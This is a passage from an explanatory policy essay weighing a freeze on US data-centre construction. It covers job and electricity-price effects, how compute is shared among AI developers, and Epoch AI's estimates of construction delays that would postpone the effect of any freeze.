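Stopping construction would eliminate many temporary jobs and fewer lasting ones. In 2017 the US Chamber of Commerce, which represents business, estimated that a typical large data centre employed about 1,700 local workers during construction and about 160 afterwards. Today's largest sites are many times bigger, but the imbalance remains. Towns would also lose property tax, unless they had already waived it to attract the developer.

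Power bills are one of the main reasons people support a freeze on new data centres. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that data centres used 4.4 per cent of American electricity in 2023 and would use between 6.7 and 12 per cent by 2028. Where power is short, fewer data centres should mean lower prices for everyone else. But if the grid has room for a new data centre, it can lower other customers' bills by helping to pay for existing lines and power stations. A rule that makes data centres pay their own costs protects other customers from higher bills where power is short, and still lets them benefit where the grid has room.

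People who worry about AI progress mainly object that a freeze affects every use of AI. felipecalerof points out that a freeze would slow the spread of less capable AI, which gives society practice in adapting. It would also hold back scientific systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The IFP report calls a ban on data centres potentially "draconian" because it would slow AI research and also deny new computing power to people working on other problems. IFP wants Congress to make data centres easier to build, and fears that a political backlash will produce bans if nobody prepares a better policy.

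If construction stopped, hospitals, universities and small companies might feel the shortage before it slowed frontier research, because frontier developers could outbid them for existing chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used between 10 and 15 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-funded developers together probably used less than half. If the five had 40 per cent and the world total stopped growing, they could keep multiplying their own compute by 3.5 a year for almost nine months before they had taken every chip. Long contracts would prevent anything so extreme, and Google and Meta would have to take some chips from their own products.

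Many supporters of a freeze on data centres aren't mainly trying to slow AI research. They object to higher electricity bills, environmental damage and the effect on the places where they live, so they have no reason to exempt data centres that serve hospitals. Turner Lee and West of the Brookings Institution take these complaints seriously but argue in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* that a freeze can't replace holding companies to account.

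Local opposition to data centres gives a freeze on building them voter support that a research tax lacks. But many of these voters might stop objecting if data centre operators paid for their own power and built away from people's homes, and AI progress would then continue as before.

### Delays that already exist

Long construction times may slow the revenue link even without any law. Epoch AI argues that investors prefer to see what one expansion earns before paying for the next. Each expansion takes longer than the last, because larger projects run into obstacles that take longer to overcome. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of the delay between planning an investment and using the compute.

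| What the developer has to do | Size of investment | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | About $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power station | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | About $30 billion | About 2 years |
| Build a new leading chip factory | About $300 billion | 4–5 years |

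On average, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of delay. When Epoch AI made the argument, OpenAI's compute was worth about $15 billion and growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, a developer would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but the longer delays would push this back to about 2035.

Spending has not slowed. OpenAI's compute spending is growing threefold a year and Anthropic's even faster, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Some builders have beaten the usual schedule, and xAI finished a 100,000-chip data centre in 122 days. Lenders have been willing to fund the next expansion before seeing the results of the last one, and developers have been able to rent existing capacity with hardly any wait. Growth this fast can't continue indefinitely, because as the leading companies take a larger share of the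 world's chips, their growth will depend more on how fast the whole industry can build.

The same delays would postpone the effect of a freeze. Centres already under construction would open on time, so a national ban on new permits from January 2027 would have little effect on compute before 2028 and would not affect the largest projects until 2029 or later. Some members of AI Futures Project expect AI to have taken over most AI research by then. A one-year freeze might delay new centres by less than a year, since developers could buy land, order equipment and draw up plans in the meantime.

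Once a freeze on building data centres had caused a shortage of compute, the shortage would last for some time after the freeze ended, because companies that got their building permits back would still have to build. A company freed from a cap on research compute, by contrast, could switch its chips back to research in an afternoon.
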